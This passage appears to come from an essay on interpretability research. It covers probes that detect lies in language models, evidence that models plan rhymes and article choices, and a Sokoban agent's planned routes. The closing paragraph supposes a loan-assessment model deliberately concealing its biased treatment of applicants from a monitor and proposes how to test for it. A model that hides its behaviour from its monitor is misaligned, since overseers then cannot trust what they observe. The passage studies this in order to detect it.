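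The first directions tested came from role-play. Each was the difference between a model's average activations when playing deceptive characters and when playing honest ones. At the middle layer, the best of these directions ranked lies across the benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset, for three of four models. But on the identical sentences from Llama, no role-play direction did better than randomly chosen directions can. On lies about knowledge, the role-play directions mostly responded to the wording of a denial, which is a correlate of lying.

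The researchers then looked for a direction that represents knowledge instead of deceit. They had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. They put the same denial after every question and took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly in two models, narrowly in a third, and not at all in the fourth. The two groups of questions also differed in topic and form, so some of the signal may come from those differences.

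This is some evidence that researchers can find one part of a lie, the speaker's knowledge, without finding a state for lying. A detector that combined the knowledge direction with a role-play direction ranked lies better than a standard probe at the same depth in all four models, although in one of them both were close to chance. At a cut-off that flagged 1% of honest answers, no detector tested caught half of the lies on any model. The knowledge direction might be a realiser in the models where it works, but to establish this, researchers would need to change it and show that the model's answers change accordingly.

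### Planning a rhyme

Research on planning has gone further in this respect because it relies more on interventions. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It could have chosen that word only at the end of the line, or chosen it in advance and written the line to lead up to it.

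Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for another word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. Features for a planned word appeared in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

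Decoding a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model planned it. Barez and colleagues advise caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can decode the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activations changes the rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's later outputs, but the model does not need to plan them.

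Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has a representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to write something earlier that makes the word fit. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next in any case, so this is not planning in their sense. "Someone who handles financial records is" is a better test, because the next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant".

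Of the five Qwen models studied most closely, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a". In the models that succeeded, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an", and removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. In the models that failed, making the "accountant" features five times as strong often corrected the mistake. When "a" was correct, the same interventions made almost no difference, presumably because the models write "a" by default. A single model can therefore choose the correct article by planning in one sentence and without planning in another.

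The "accountant" features seemed simply to represent accountants, not to be specific to planning. They were part of a plan because, in that sentence, they affected a word that came before "accountant". So the model may have no variable for planning, much as Ryle's university is not one of the buildings, but the experiments show fairly convincingly that it planned. They also identify a causal role that researchers can look for in other models, whose features will be different.

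Evidence of planning varies from model to model. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports it in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights, on rhymes and on questions where "a" or "an" comes before the answer. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to suit it. Jacopin tested four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, and found no sign that they stored a plan at the line break. Adding a word's feature there usually made that word the first in the next line and didn't change the rhyme. In another test, he replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a matching poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing.

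Jacopin does not take this to refute the finding about Claude, since his models were far smaller. His models could also have looked back at the earlier lines when they needed the rhyme, or kept a plan somewhere other than the line break. If they were improvising, then different models use different algorithms to write rhyming verse. A definition of planning by its causal role distinguishes these models, while a purely behavioural definition could do so only if what they write differs in some way.

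### From plans to goals

An agent trained to play Sokoban offers a similar case. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the readings formed a route, which often improved when the agent had extra time before moving. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different route, the agent often took it. This is strong evidence of a realiser in that agent. The square-by-square layout suits a network that processes a grid, and there is no reason to expect it in a language model.

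A route through a puzzle and a rhyme for a couplet are short-lived aims. The causal-role definition of a goal requires that changing one state would redirect a model across many tasks, and none of the experiments with rhymes or Sokoban tests this.

To test for planned deception, researchers could look for a state that represents what a listener will come to believe, rather than probe for deceit in general. They could then alter that state and see whether the model chooses a different message. If the loan model was planning to conceal something from its monitor, changing its representation of what the monitor would notice should change how it described applicants. If it had only acquired a reflex, it would keep writing harshly about the same nationalities, or the researchers would find no such representation to change.
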